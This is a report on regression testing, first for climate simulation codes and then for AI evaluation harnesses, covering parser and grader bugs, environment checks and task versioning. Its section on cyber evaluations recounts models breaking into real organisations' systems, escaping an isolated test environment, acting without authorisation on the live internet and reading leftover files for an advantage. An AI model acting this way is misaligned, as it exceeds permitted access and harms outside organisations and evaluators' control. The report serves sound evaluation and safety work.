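All ten changes that failed were fairly large. The one that came closest to passing lowered the dust setting from 0.55 to 0.45. Passing a test like this is weak evidence that the code has no smaller errors. A year of simulation is also still a long time to wait for a routine check.

Milroy, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Nine time steps*, cut each run from one simulated year to nine time steps, or about four and a half hours. Price-Broncucia and colleagues later worked out how to set up this short test for other models and for newer versions of CESM. The test needed new settings because the atmosphere code had grown from 108 usable output variables to 275, and it now took 130 components to capture 95% of the variation. With that many components and the old limit of two standard deviations, the formula above gives a false-alarm rate of over 4%, so the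 later team widened the limit to 2.24. They also raised the number of reference runs to 1,800, because with too few the analysis underestimates how much the smaller components normally vary, and harmless runs fail too often.

Price-Broncucia and colleagues also tried the test on MPAS-A, another atmospheric model. They rewrote a short piece of code that sets a minimum viscosity in the top layers of the atmosphere, once correctly and once with a common mistake, a count that was off by one. Neither version reproduced the original output exactly. After six simulated hours, the typical difference in horizontal wind from the original was 0.12430 for the correct version and 0.12436 for the faulty one, too close for any tolerance on that difference to usefully separate them. The researchers then made 30 runs of each version and tested every possible set of three. The correct version failed in 0.22%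 of the sets, and the faulty one failed in all of them.

To find the smallest change the test could detect, they altered four physical settings by 0.1% to 100%. A 10% change to any of the four made the test fail every time. Below 10%, detection depended on the setting, and the test could detect even a 0.1% change in the height at which the model starts to damp vertical motion.

A harmless-looking change could have as large an effect. On a new computing cluster, 88% of the MPAS-A sets failed with fused multiply-add on and 0.10% failed with it off. The fused operation should in theory be more accurate, since it rounds less often. The test can show that two versions differ, but not which is better.

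With short runs, the statistical test takes little enough computing time for ordinary CI. NCAR's *MPAS-Model-CI*, a repository for testing MPAS automatically, makes three slightly different runs on every push and pull request and compares them with the reference ensemble. It also has bit-for-bit tests for changes that should not change any digit of the output, such as splitting the same grid among four processes instead of one.

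### E3SM's nightly test

*Enhanced climate reproducibility testing with false discovery rate correction* (Kelleher and Mahajan, 2026) describes a nightly E3SM test that compares an ensemble of 30 new runs of the current code with 30 baseline runs of the accepted version. Each run covers 14 simulated months on a very coarse grid, and the test discards the first two months, when the model is still settling down. As in CESM, the test reduces each run to annual global averages, here of 120 output fields.

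For each field, the test compares the 30 old values with the 30 new ones using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which is based on the share of runs in each group that fall below a given value. If 20 of the 30 old runs but only 9 of the 30 new ones have global cloud cover below some value, the gap at that value is 11 out of 30. The test statistic is the largest gap at any value. With 30 runs in each group, 11 out of 30 is the smallest gap that counts as a difference at the 5% level.

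Since there are 120 fields, a few will differ by chance every night, and they tend to differ together because the fields are correlated. To find out how many differences to expect, the developers drew two sets of 30 runs at random from 150 runs of the unchanged model, and repeated this 500 times. Based on these draws, they set the nightly test to fail if more than 13 fields differ, which should happen by chance on 5% of nights.

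False alarms were more common in practice. The statistical test failed on four of the 53 nights (7.5%) when bit-for-bit tests confirmed that the model had not changed. This is weak evidence that the threshold was wrong, because a test with a true false-alarm rate of 5% would fail four or more times in 53 nights about a quarter of the time. Still, Kelleher and Mahajan had another reason to doubt the threshold, which came from an early version of the model. When they repeated the exercise with current code, they got a threshold of 11 fields instead of 13, which would produce more false alarms.

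Another weakness of counting is that a field that barely differs counts the same as one that has changed beyond doubt, so an error that drastically altered three fields and left the rest alone would pass.

### Correcting for 120 chances to fail

Kelleher and Mahajan addressed both problems with a false-discovery-rate correction, a standard statistical method from 1995. It uses the p-value of each field, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if nothing has changed. The test sorts the 120 p-values from smallest to largest and compares the one at position i with

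0.05 × i / 120

It then finds the last position at which the p-value is at or below this limit, and counts the field there and all those before it as changed. The whole test fails if any field counts as changed.

The limit is strictest at the top of the list, where the smallest p-value has to be below about 0.0004 to cause a failure alone. That takes a gap of 16 runs out of 30 instead of 11. The limit relaxes further down the list, so ten fields can together cause a failure if all their p-values are below about 0.004.

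Suppose on Monday 14 fields have p-values between 0.01 and 0.05 and the others are higher. The old test fails because 14 is more than 13. The corrected test passes because the limit at position 14 is only 0.0058. On Tuesday, a single field has a p-value of 0.0003 and nothing else is unusual. The old test passes and the corrected one fails.

The correction limits the expected share of false findings among the fields that the test reports as changed. If the model has not changed, any such report is false, so limiting that share to 5% also limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%. The test can therefore always use a threshold of one changed field, and the team no longer needs hundreds of extra runs to recalibrate the threshold after a major model revision. The ensembles for recalibration had taken about 3,700 node-hours, compared with 53 for one night's 30 runs.

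On the same 53 nights, the corrected test failed once (1.9%). That failure came from one aerosol field with a very small p-value, on a night when the old test passed. The difference between one failure and four is too small to show much. Kelleher and Mahajan got better evidence from a larger experiment, in which they made 17 comparisons of an ensemble with itself. For each comparison, they drew 1,000 pairs of 30-run samples from the same population, so every failure was a false alarm. The false alarm rate averaged 4.8% for the old method with its new threshold of 11, and 3.3% with the correction.

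They also measured how often each method caught a real change. They made 120 runs at each of several values of three physical settings and compared random groups of 30 with the unmodified model. One setting controls how quickly vertical gusts die down. When they raised it by 5%, the old method detected the change more than 80% of the time and the corrected one more than 90%. At 10%, both methods almost always detected it. But a 1% increase led to test failures only 3 to 4% of the time, no better than the false-alarm rate. The model responds less to the setting for the drag that mountains exert on the air. A 10% increase in that setting was nearly undetectable, and it took a 40% increase to reach a detection rate above 90%.

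For most of these changes, the correction both reduced false alarms and improved detection. The exception was mountain drag. There, the correction brought little or no gain with the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, and sometimes a small loss, unless the change was large.

The nightly test has also caught two real errors, one from a change to the chemistry of cloud water and the other from a change to the handling of ozone. The developers expected both changes to alter the digits of the output but not the climate. The test failed each time, and they found that the first change had altered the balance of incoming and outgoing radiation through its effect on clouds, and that the second had raised ozone levels in the lower atmosphere. They withdrew and reworked both changes. The corrected method also detected the problem.

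### What the method needs

Both teams start from a reference distribution that they trust for reasons outside the test. Baker and colleagues admit that they can never be absolutely sure theirs is right, and they rely partly on the experience of CESM's climate scientists. The range of the reference runs matters as much as their correctness, because the test will reject harmless changes if the range is too narrow, as may have happened on the three other machines, and miss errors if it is too wide. A trusted reference result, one of the four premises, is still required, but it is now a distribution, and someone has to decide which kinds of variation to include in it.

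The runs also have to use little enough computing time to be repeated. Both teams tested something smaller than what scientists use, either a few hours of simulation or a very coarse grid, and reduced the output to global averages. In *HECT*, Dalmasso, Vincent and colleagues (2020) estimate that one short CESM run produces about 1.7 billion numbers, which the test reduces to 50. They proposed training a classifier to tell old runs from new ones using the detailed output, which could reveal local changes that disappear in a global average, but they had not yet tried it on CESM. E3SM's coarse grid also loses detail, but Kelleher and Mahajan checked the test once at the standard resolution, and a 5% change in the gust setting caused a clear failure there too.

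A team can interpret a pass only if it has tried the test on changes of known size. Otherwise, a pass might mean that the code is fine or that the test is too weak to detect a problem. Kelleher and Mahajan ran such experiments, so they can tell a developer whose change passes that its effect is probably smaller than that of a 5% change in the gust setting. Trying harmless changes is just as important, since a test that fails everything would also catch every error. Evaluators of AI models could fairly easily plant a fault in a scorer, such as marking every twentieth refusal as compliance, and see whether their regression test fails, though how many repeated answers they would need is a separate statistical problem.

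Finally, developers have to replace the reference whenever they deliberately change the model's climate. CESM's engineers generate a new ensemble several times a year for this reason, and E3SM's do so after scientists with the relevant expertise have approved the change. Each CESM release includes a summary of its own reference ensemble, so a user who installs the model on a new machine needs only three runs to check it. If a mistake is too small to detect and the team then replaces the reference for another reason, the new reference will include the mistake and can hide it.

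These tests are of little help in checking deliberate changes to the results. *Specification and Verification for Climate Modeling* (Altuntas, Baker and colleagues, 2025) points out that the statistical approach works when a change should leave the scientific conclusions alone, but that a new physical process is supposed to alter the results and needs other checks. For AI evaluation, this suggests that ensemble tests are better suited to regression testing the harness than the model, because a new model snapshot is also supposed to behave differently.

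## Testing the evaluation code itself

The parts of an evaluation harness that load questions, build prompts, find and mark answers, and average the marks are ordinary code that should behave the same way every time. A team can test them as the heat-flow team tests its wall, by comparing one run with a stored result, and can even require an exact match. Only the model's replies, a judge model's marks, and an agent's actions in its sandbox vary, because they depend on a live model.

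Premise 1 of the argument for transfer is that harnesses suffer the defects that regression tests catch. There is no shortage of defects. Inspect, the harness from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), had 11 releases between October 6 and October 31, 2026, and AISI's *Changelog* (2026) lists fixes to almost every part that should give the same output each time:

| Part of the harness | Fault that the developers fixed in October 2026 |
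|---|---|
| Data loading | A blank option in a multiple-choice question could shift the letters of the answers |
| Prompt construction | The harness could move a question's text behind its images, whatever order the author had chosen |
| Scoring | Two scorers could give a perfect score when the target was empty after clean-up |
| Limits | The harness could send another request after a run had used exactly its token allowance |
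| Logging | A logged message could change if the agent edited it later |

Before a scorer compares an answer with its target, it often strips out differences that don't matter, such as capitals and punctuation. The scoring fault arises when the target is a single punctuation mark, since stripping can then leave nothing to compare. AISI warns that the repair to the prompts may shift baselines when people rerun evaluations that contain images. Even a correct fix can therefore make new scores incomparable with older ones, and the task then needs a new version number.

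The October fixes also include a correction to one of Inspect's own tests, which previously would have passed whatever the code did. Introducing a fault on purpose, as the climate modellers did, is a quick way to find such tests.

### An answer in brackets

Suppose a task has 200 multiple-choice questions, and the prompt tells the model to end its reply with a line such as "ANSWER: C". The parser, the code that extracts the answer, looks for the word ANSWER, a colon, a space and a letter from A to D. The old snapshot follows the format exactly, gets 150 questions right and scores 75%.

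The new snapshot answers 160 of the 200 questions correctly, but in 40 of its replies it writes "ANSWER: (C)". The parser finds a bracket where a letter should be and returns nothing, without crashing or showing an error message, so the scorer marks the question wrong. If 32 of those 40 answers were right, the new snapshot scores 128 out of 200, or 64%. The model's accuracy rose 5 points, from 75% to 80%, but its reported score fell 11 points.

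One way to catch this fault is to test the parser on stored transcripts. The team copies some real replies from its logs, and a person writes down the letter that the parser should find in each. The CI service then runs the parser on these replies after every change to the code:

| End of the stored reply | Correct answer | Letter the parser finds | Letter it should find |
|---|---|---|---|
| ANSWER: C | C | C | C |
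| ANSWER: (C) | C | none | C |
| ANSWER: (B) | C | none | B |
| ANSWER: C or D | C | C | none |

A test that stored only the marks would miss the fault in the third row, because B is wrong anyway, so it is better to store the extracted letter as well. The last row guards against a parser that is too lenient. This parser gives the model credit for hedging between two options, and a developer who loosens it to accept brackets could easily add more mistakes of that kind.

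Tests on stored transcripts start after the model has replied, so they can't reveal a fault in the prompt. To look for one, the team can run the whole harness without any AI by using a mock model, which returns text the tester wrote in advance. In a test with four questions, the mock might give a right answer in brackets, a right answer without them, a wrong answer, and an error in place of a reply. The score should be 50% if a failed request counts as wrong, or 67% if the harness leaves it out. Either rule is defensible, but the team has to choose one, and the test will then fail if someone changes it by accident.

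The mock can also save the prompt it receives, and the test can compare this word for word with a stored prompt. That would have caught the text that moved behind the images. To test the limit on tool calls, the mock can request another call every time, and the harness should stop it after the permitted number.

These harness regression tests take seconds and cost nothing in model fees. But on the day the new snapshot arrived, all the stored replies came from the old one, so every test would have passed. A mock model would have helped only if someone had thought to test bracketed replies beforehand. A simple safeguard is to count replies without a recognisable answer separately from wrong answers. That count would have jumped from 0 to 40, and someone would probably have opened a transcript to find out why. Once the team has added a bracketed reply to the stored set, the tests will catch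 any later change that brings the fault back.

Once the prompt changes, stored replies can still test the parser, but they no longer show how a model responds to the task.

Harness faults can also exaggerate a new model's improvement. Arize's *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust* describes how Buleandra, of Anthropic's Applied AI team, saw what looked like a substantial gain in a newer model. He read the transcripts before reporting it. The model had started adding LIMIT clauses, which cap the number of rows a database query returns, and this happened to avoid a defect in the harness. After he repaired the harness, much of the gain disappeared.

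### What 16,560 issues show

For *Towards Evaluation Engineering*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 19,638 GitHub issues from 57 open-source evaluation harnesses. An issue can be a bug report, a feature request or a question. Each harness had at least 500 stars, GitHub's measure of popularity, and some activity in the past year.

Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 377 issues by hand. They then adjusted the instructions for an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, until its labels mostly matched their final ones, and used it to label the rest. This left 16,560 issues that affected how evaluations ran, each labelled with one stage of the process and one root cause. The root-cause labels are somewhat uncertain, because the two researchers initially agreed on only 78% of them.

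The stage in which a harness loads its model, dataset and any judge had 41.4% of the issues, the most of any stage. The most common root causes were missing features (24.3%), poor documentation (20.3%) and missing checks on inputs and outputs (17.2%). Regression tests can't catch missing features or poor documentation, so Premise 1 applies to a little over half of the issues at most.

Scoring errors, in which the code runs but produces a wrong number, made up 8.3% of all issues, or about 1,370. They were the most common cause of issues in the stage that marks the answers and combines the marks, accounting for 25.9%.

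Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that these percentages count reports and don't measure harm to published scores. A faulty formula may prompt a single complaint after affecting every score that depends on it, while a failed installation may prompt dozens without affecting any. The 8.3% figure for scoring errors also probably underestimates their share of all faults, because users notice a crash at once but may never report a wrong number that looks plausible.

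One of the scoring errors was in a function in a library from the company Hugging Face. The function was supposed to measure how well a model outlines objects in a picture, by dividing the number of pixels the model marked correctly by the number that either belong to the object or were marked by the model. The code left the wrongly marked pixels out of the second number. If a cat covers 100 pixels and a model marks those 100 and another 100 around them, the correct score is 50%, but the faulty function gives 100%. The function kept returning believable scores until a user compared them with those from another implementation.

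Several other cases come from LM Eval, a widely used harness for language models. A bug gave LLaMA-3.1-8B nearly perfect scores for summarising documents, and a user discovered the bug by looking up the figures in a published paper. The code for BBQ, a test of social bias, assumed that answers meaning "unknown" sat at fixed positions in a list, so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers when someone ran it on a dataset with a different layout. On TriviaQA, a quiz, Llama-2-7B scored 61.5% with one program for running models and 7.0% with another, because the programs handled the text differently.

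Zhao and colleagues recommend two kinds of test for scoring code that work even if nobody knows the correct score. Differential testing compares the results of two independent implementations, which is how the user found the fault in the picture scores. Metamorphic testing checks whether a score responds to a change as it should. For example, marking more of the background as cat should lower the score, but with the faulty function it doesn't.

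Few of the harnesses offer features that simulation teams rely on. Twelve of the 57 (21.1%) provide a container image, 13 (22.8%) can report the uncertainty around a score, and five (8.8%) can alert users when performance drops between runs. These alerts are for the people who run evaluations, so a harness without them could still have thorough tests of its own code.

### Bugs that were there from the start

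According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, the company's model Claude Opus 4.5 initially scored 42% on CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce the results of scientific papers. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader had rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". Some task descriptions were also ambiguous, and some tasks involved randomness that made their results impossible to reproduce exactly. After the researcher's corrections and a switch to a less restrictive scaffold, the model scored 95%.

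Grading errors account for only part of the 53-point difference. According to the leaderboard page for *CORE-Bench Hard*, the version in which agents reproduce a full paper, the new scaffold drastically outperformed the old one, especially after manual scoring fixed "a few grading errors". The maintainers have since declared the benchmark solved.

The rejected answer differs from the expected one by about 0.005%. It would also have failed under Climate REF's relative tolerance of 10⁻⁶, but passed under 10⁻⁴. A very tight tolerance makes sense for checking that a program matches its own earlier output, but much less sense for grading an agent that has sensibly rounded its answer to two decimal places.

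Anthropic describes a worse fault in METR's benchmark, which measures how long a task an AI agent can complete. The instructions for several tasks were to reach a certain score, but the grader required a higher one, so models that followed the instructions did worse than models that ignored them. An audit of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of technical work on a computer, found that a task could ask for a script without specifying where to save it, while the grader checked only one location.

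These graders were already faulty when first accepted, as the formula for the picture scores apparently was. A regression test would have preserved the error, as with the concrete wall's diffusivity. Premise 1 is therefore only partly true. Regression tests can catch a broken parser or a dataset that changes upstream, but several of the most damaging documented faults were present from the start, and catching those requires verification before the team stores any reference results.

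Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for each task, a working answer that must pass every grader. For CORE-Bench, a reference solution with the full-length number would have passed, so exposing the grading fault would have required a second correct answer with fewer digits. It also makes sense to include a wrong answer that must fail. Anthropic treats a capable model's score of zero over many attempts as a sign that the task is probably broken.

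People still have to read transcripts, because a test author can't anticipate every correct answer. Anthropic says it doesn't take a score at face value until someone has read transcripts.

### How Inspect Evals checks its evaluations

Inspect Evals, the collection of ready-made evaluations for Inspect, uses most of these methods, although its practice has changed. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes the earlier practice, when the repository held more than 70 evaluations. Volunteers copied many of them from research papers, working in pairs to check each other's code. Tools and scorers written for a particular evaluation needed unit tests, which the CI service ran. But the automatic tests were basic, and people checked by hand that an evaluation ran from start to finish. They also read logs to confirm that a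 strong model or a human could complete the tasks.

To check a finished copy, contributors ran a leading model on it and compared the score with the published one. They had to investigate any difference of more than 5%. Such differences were fairly common, often because settings such as the temperature were unpublished, so a mismatch didn't necessarily mean the copy was wrong. The original code also sometimes had bugs, so a copy could match the published score and still be wrong.

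Cost weakened the check further. Contributors were supposed to run the whole dataset if they could, but often used a random sample capped at $100 or 10 to 20% of the data. Suppose the sample has 100 questions, the published score is 50%, and the rule allows a difference of five percentage points. A perfect copy would pass about 73% of the time, and a copy whose parser loses three right answers in every hundred questions would pass about 65% of the time. The check can find a badly broken evaluation but can hardly distinguish these two copies. Running the parser on stored transcripts would reveal the error at no cost, provided they included one of the lost answers.

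The check also had to be repeated by hand whenever someone updated an evaluation. Abbas and colleagues describe this as a substantial burden and wanted to automate the check.

As of 2026, Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* requires contributors to add unit tests for any change to non-trivial logic. The tests should use Inspect's built-in mock model and imitate outside services so that they never access the network. They should also avoid starting real containers. Instead, the author supplies the output that a sandbox command would have produced, and the test checks how the evaluation responds.

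The CI service runs the ordinary tests and skips those marked as slow, such as tests that build containers. A separate nightly job runs the slow tests and detects any that their authors forgot to mark. Before submitting a change, a contributor has to run the evaluation with a real model on a few samples, perhaps ten, and analyse the transcripts where relevant. The guide's instructions also include comparing results with a reference implementation, if there is one, and documenting the causes of any discrepancy, but they don't repeat the 5% rule.

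The biggest change is that Inspect Evals no longer accepts the code of new evaluations. Authors keep it in their own repositories and add an entry to a register. The project offers them a template, but its automatic checks don't run the test suite unless the author adds that step. The old code quality standards are now only advice. The tests for existing evaluations have probably improved since 2025, but how carefully new evaluations are tested depends much more on their authors.

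### Solvable tasks and working tools

A unit test with a mock sandbox can show that an evaluation responds correctly to a given output, but not that the real sandbox would produce that output. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent evaluations depend on many pieces of software, and that a bug in any of them may make a task impossible to solve. A low score caused by such a bug would show little about the model.

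Before a run, a script can carry out the reference solution in the real environment. If the script fails, an agent will probably fail too. The script should also use each tool at least once. In the phishing task, it could send a message with the mail tool and check that the message arrives in the sandbox's own mailbox.

The environment should be the same at the start of every attempt. Anthropic found that Claude had gained an unfair advantage on some internal tasks by reading the version history left from previous attempts. A script can check for leftovers by comparing the list of files before each attempt with a stored list. Shared limits are harder to spot, because if several attempts fail when the machine runs out of memory, they may look like independent failures of the model.

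Even experienced evaluators make configuration mistakes. In 2026, AISI compared two cyber ranges, simulated networks for testing hacking skills, in 122 runs with seven models. According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI found that some runs of one challenge were misconfigured, which may have made them harder.

### The network that was supposed to be closed

In a capture-the-flag exercise, a model has to break into a machine on a simulated network and retrieve hidden text called the flag. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during such exercises. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a fourth incident. The same outside company had built all the environments. The prompts told the models they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

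A simple check would very likely have caught this. A script tries to reach several outside addresses from each machine the model can use, and the evaluation doesn't start if any address responds. Anthropic says in its July report that carefully validating every internet path beforehand would have helped reveal the problem sooner.

Other checks might also have helped. In two of the exercises, the model had trouble reaching its simulated target and then looked elsewhere. A scripted solution might have failed at the same point. In one of them, the made-up company had the same name as a real website's domain, which someone could have found by looking it up. The prompts also didn't specify which systems were part of the exercise, which a reviewer with a checklist could have noticed.

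Finding the problem afterwards took much more work. The first search covered about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access. Anthropic found that set in August, and it included the fourth incident, from January. Anthropic then searched roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. This turned up the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

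However, a check before the run shows only that the network is closed at the start, and a capable model may open it later. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. An attempt to reach the internet before the run would presumably have failed, so the check would have passed. Evaluators therefore also need to monitor the network during the run.

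The check also doesn't help when internet access is deliberate. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at AISI, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet, which AISI had intentionally let it access.

A test of the environment can't show how a model will behave when the environment is faulty. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to a failure of the harness and its operation than to a failure of alignment. By September, it had concluded that the models' behaviour was also misaligned, because they had explained away evidence that the systems were real and had pursued their task recklessly. It still believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. But its tests before release had not revealed misalignment this severe, so it added a deliberately misconfigured exercise in which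 the model can't reach the flag without leaving the permitted systems.

### A range without a planned solution

AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, simulates a company network with strong security controls. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) explains that its designers planted no route into the network so that they could find out whether a model could discover one alone. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. However, Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that a setup error in the test gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start.

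If the head start was extra access, a script could have caught it by comparing the agent's accounts and permissions with those in the range's design. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, the large difference between the models is still informative. The error matters more for the claim that a model can break into a network like this from the intended starting point.

The designers had no planned solution to run, so they could not check in the usual way that the task was solvable. Until a model succeeded, a failure could have meant that the model was too weak or that the network had no way in. A mistake in the setup is also hard to tell apart from a legitimate discovery, because the models are supposed to find weaknesses the designers overlooked. To separate the two, someone has to read the transcripts of the successful runs and check whether those runs depended on the head start. If they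 did, AISI would have to correct the setup and rerun the models.

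## Versioning tasks, models and judges so that scores stay comparable

When evaluators correct a faulty setup, change the dataset, extend the time limit or switch to another judge model, their earlier scores belong to a different test. Premise 3 requires testers to hold everything fixed except the item under test. The heat-flow team could do that by keeping a copy of its code and a file with three temperatures, but an evaluation has more parts, and other companies own some of them.

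### What a run has to record

Anyone who wants to repeat a run, or compare it with a later one, has to know what went into it:

| Part of the run | What to record | Who can change or withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Version number and commit | The task's maintainers |
| Dataset | Exact revision, and which samples the run used | The dataset's publisher |
| Harness | Versions of the harness and its main packages | The harness developers |
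| Scaffold | Prompts, tools, retry rules and version | The evaluator, or the vendor of a commercial agent |
| Model snapshot | Full name, and the company serving it | The model's developer or host |
| Judge model | The same details, plus the grading prompt | The judge's developer or host |
| Sampling settings | Temperature, maximum answer length, any random seed | The evaluator |
| Container | Identifier of the exact image | The evaluator, who should keep a copy |
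| Limits | Time, tokens and number of attempts | The evaluator |

The last column matters most for premise 3, because a team that records the name of a model snapshot still can't keep the snapshot itself if it runs only on the developer's servers.

A harness can record most of this automatically. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) present an open-source tool for evaluations in which a judge model compares two answers. The tool saves each run to one folder, with the exact command, the settings, the software versions and the judge's verdict on every pair of answers. They built it partly because earlier tools rarely logged enough for anyone to repeat a run.

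### Small fixes that change scores

Many software projects number their releases by semantic versioning, which uses three numbers, such as 2.3.1. The first rises when a change could break programs that use the software, the second when the developers add a feature, and the third, the "patch" number, when they fix a bug. Under Inspect Evals' *Versioning and Changelog Policy*, removing an evaluation raises the first number, and correcting a scorer raises the patch number.

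This lets a user know whether her scripts will still run, but it is of little help for comparing scores. In the refusal task from the first section, adding "I won't" to the phrases the scorer matches would be a patch because it breaks nobody's program, yet it raises the new snapshot's refusal rate from 80% to 95%. Renaming a setting could break every user's script without changing any score.

Inspect Evals therefore gives each task its own version in the form N-X, following the rules in its *Task Versioning* document. N is the comparability version, a number that rises whenever a change could make a model's old and new results incomparable. Examples are a new prompt, a different dataset, or a bug fix that affects results. X is a letter for the task's interface. It advances when developers rename a setting, because old commands then fail, or add an option, such as one to shuffle the questions,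 because commands that use the option would fail on an older version.

New evaluations start at version 1-A. Neither the number nor the letter ever goes back, so 1-C can become 2-C or 2-D but never 2-A. The developers have to describe each new version in a changelog. Some evaluations contain several tasks that share a changelog, and their versions rise together, so a higher number means only that a task's scores may have shifted.

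Someone still has to judge whether a change *could* affect scores. N has to rise if rescoring stored transcripts changes any marks, but it may have to rise even if none change, because a newer model may word its answers differently and the change may still affect its marks, as in the refusal task.

N describes only the task, which runs on a separate package, Inspect. Inspect's October fix to the order of text and images could shift scores even though nobody had edited the task. A careful comparison has to check the package versions as well as N, and Inspect's log records both.

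### A longer time limit

Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* takes its example from MLE-bench, a benchmark that has models enter machine-learning competitions. The task reached version 3-A on February 19, 2026, when the developers dropped a competition that had become unavailable. A week later it became 4-B because they had raised the time limit for each sample to six minutes, which can change scores, and added settings for processors and memory, which change the interface.

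Suppose a user runs GPT-4o on version 3, upgrades the package and then runs GPT-5 on version 4. The share of valid submissions rises from 0.909 to 0.955. GPT-5 may be better, or it may have benefited from the extra time. The user can settle this in two ways. A backfill re-runs GPT-4o on version 4. Freezing means installing the old package again and running GPT-5 on version 3. With both, she would have all four scores:

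| | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 3 | 0.909 | 0.940 | 0.031 |
| Version 4 | 0.920 | 0.955 | 0.035 |

The project describes these scores as illustrative, so they are no evidence about either model. They do show how the accounting works. The original comparison gave a rise of 0.046. The backfill attributes 0.035 of it to the model and 0.011 to the new version of the task, while freezing attributes 0.031 to the model and 0.015 to the task. The two remedies disagree slightly because the extra time helps GPT-5 a little more than GPT-4o. (All of these differences are also within the noise, by the project's own rule of ignoring anything below about two standard errors.)

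Freezing usually takes fewer runs than backfilling. To compare a new model with ten older ones, a team needs ten extra runs for a backfill but only one on the frozen version. The team must also repeat the backfill each time the version number rises.

However, freezing also preserves the old version's faults. A frozen refusal task, for example, would keep the scorer that misses "I won't". Freezing makes more sense when the new version is only different, as with a longer time limit, and less sense when the change fixed a fault that might affect the new model more than the old one.

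A frozen version can also stop working. A team still using the MLE-bench version before 3-A would presumably have run into the missing competition, and keeping the code would not have restored the data. It helps to store a copy of the dataset with the code, if the licence allows it.

### Four versions behind each MTEB result

The Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB) tests embedding models, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a search engine, for example, can find other texts with a similar meaning. More than 170 people have contributed to it. Chung, Kerboua and colleagues (2025), in *Maintaining MTEB*, describe how the project keeps track of four kinds of version:

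- A task gets a new version when its evaluation procedure changes, for example in how it draws samples.
- Each dataset points to an exact revision at its source. The maintainers move to a new revision when they find mislabelled or duplicate examples.
- Each model points to a particular checkpoint, meaning a saved copy of its weights, or to a version of a company's API, the service through which outside programs use the model.
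- The MTEB package follows semantic versioning.

Each result includes the versions of the package, dataset and model, and the project fixes random seeds so that tasks involving chance make the same choices each time. Chung and colleagues say that anyone with the same versions will get identical results on any machine. That is probably too strong for the last few digits, because rounding differs between processors, but the scores should be very close.

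The maintainers admit that they didn't always follow their own versioning rules for the package. While rebuilding it to cover many more languages, they sometimes put breaking changes into minor or patch releases, which frequent users found confusing and frustrating. Version numbers are reliable only when maintainers follow their rules, so a team that relies on one should still pin the exact release and read the changelog.

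MTEB's maintainers also found that using the right versions was not enough to reproduce a score. Their leaderboard used to show scores that model developers had reported. When the maintainers tried to reproduce them, they learned that some models expect "query:" before a search and "passage:" before a text, and that others need special settings. The BGE models scored much lower than their developers had reported until MTEB added support for such prefixes. The project now requires a reference implementation for each model, which is working code that shows how to call it.

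### METR's second baseline

METR's time horizon is a widely cited measure of what AI agents can do, and a revision in 2026 shows what a large backfill involves. METR first estimates how long each task in its suite takes a human expert. It then fits a curve to a model's successes and failures:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, and β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The curve passes through 50% when t equals h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

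In January, METR (2026) released version 1.1 of these estimates. It had added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. The suite grew from 170 tasks to 228, and the number of tasks of eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. Most of the removed or updated tasks had confusing instructions, faulty scoring, or loopholes that let a model score well without doing the work. METR also moved from its own evaluation software, Vivaria, to Inspect.

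It re-estimated 14 of the 33 models that had old estimates. Some of the others were no longer public, some were too far behind the best models of their time to affect the trend, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have needed a substantially different scaffold.

The estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 minutes to 214 and the one for Claude Opus 4.5 from 289 to 320, while the estimate for a GPT-4 snapshot from November 2023 fell from 8.5 minutes to 3.6. Because estimates mostly rose for recent models and fell for the oldest, the trend became steeper. Since 2023, the best models' time horizon had doubled every 165 days by the old estimates and every 131 days by the new ones. The models themselves had not changed, although the two trends use slightly different sets of models.

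METR points out that most new estimates lie within the old confidence intervals. This is only mildly reassuring, because those intervals allow for an entirely new set of tasks, and the two suites overlap heavily. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so version 1.1 measures a slightly different quantity. A backfill makes the 14 models' version 1.1 scores comparable with each other, but not with scores from version 1.

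For the whole period since 2019, METR got the same doubling time as before, 196 days. But it had to reuse the old estimates for the three earliest models, so some of that agreement comes from shared data.

METR also tried to separate the effect of the new tasks from that of the new software, and ran three models in all four combinations. These are their time horizons in minutes:

| | GPT-4o | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 |
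|---|---|---|---|
| Old tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 | 56 | 94 |
| Old tasks, Inspect | 6.0 | 59 | 78 |
| New tasks, Vivaria | 6 | 56 | 116 |
| New tasks, Inspect | 5 | 57 | 119 |

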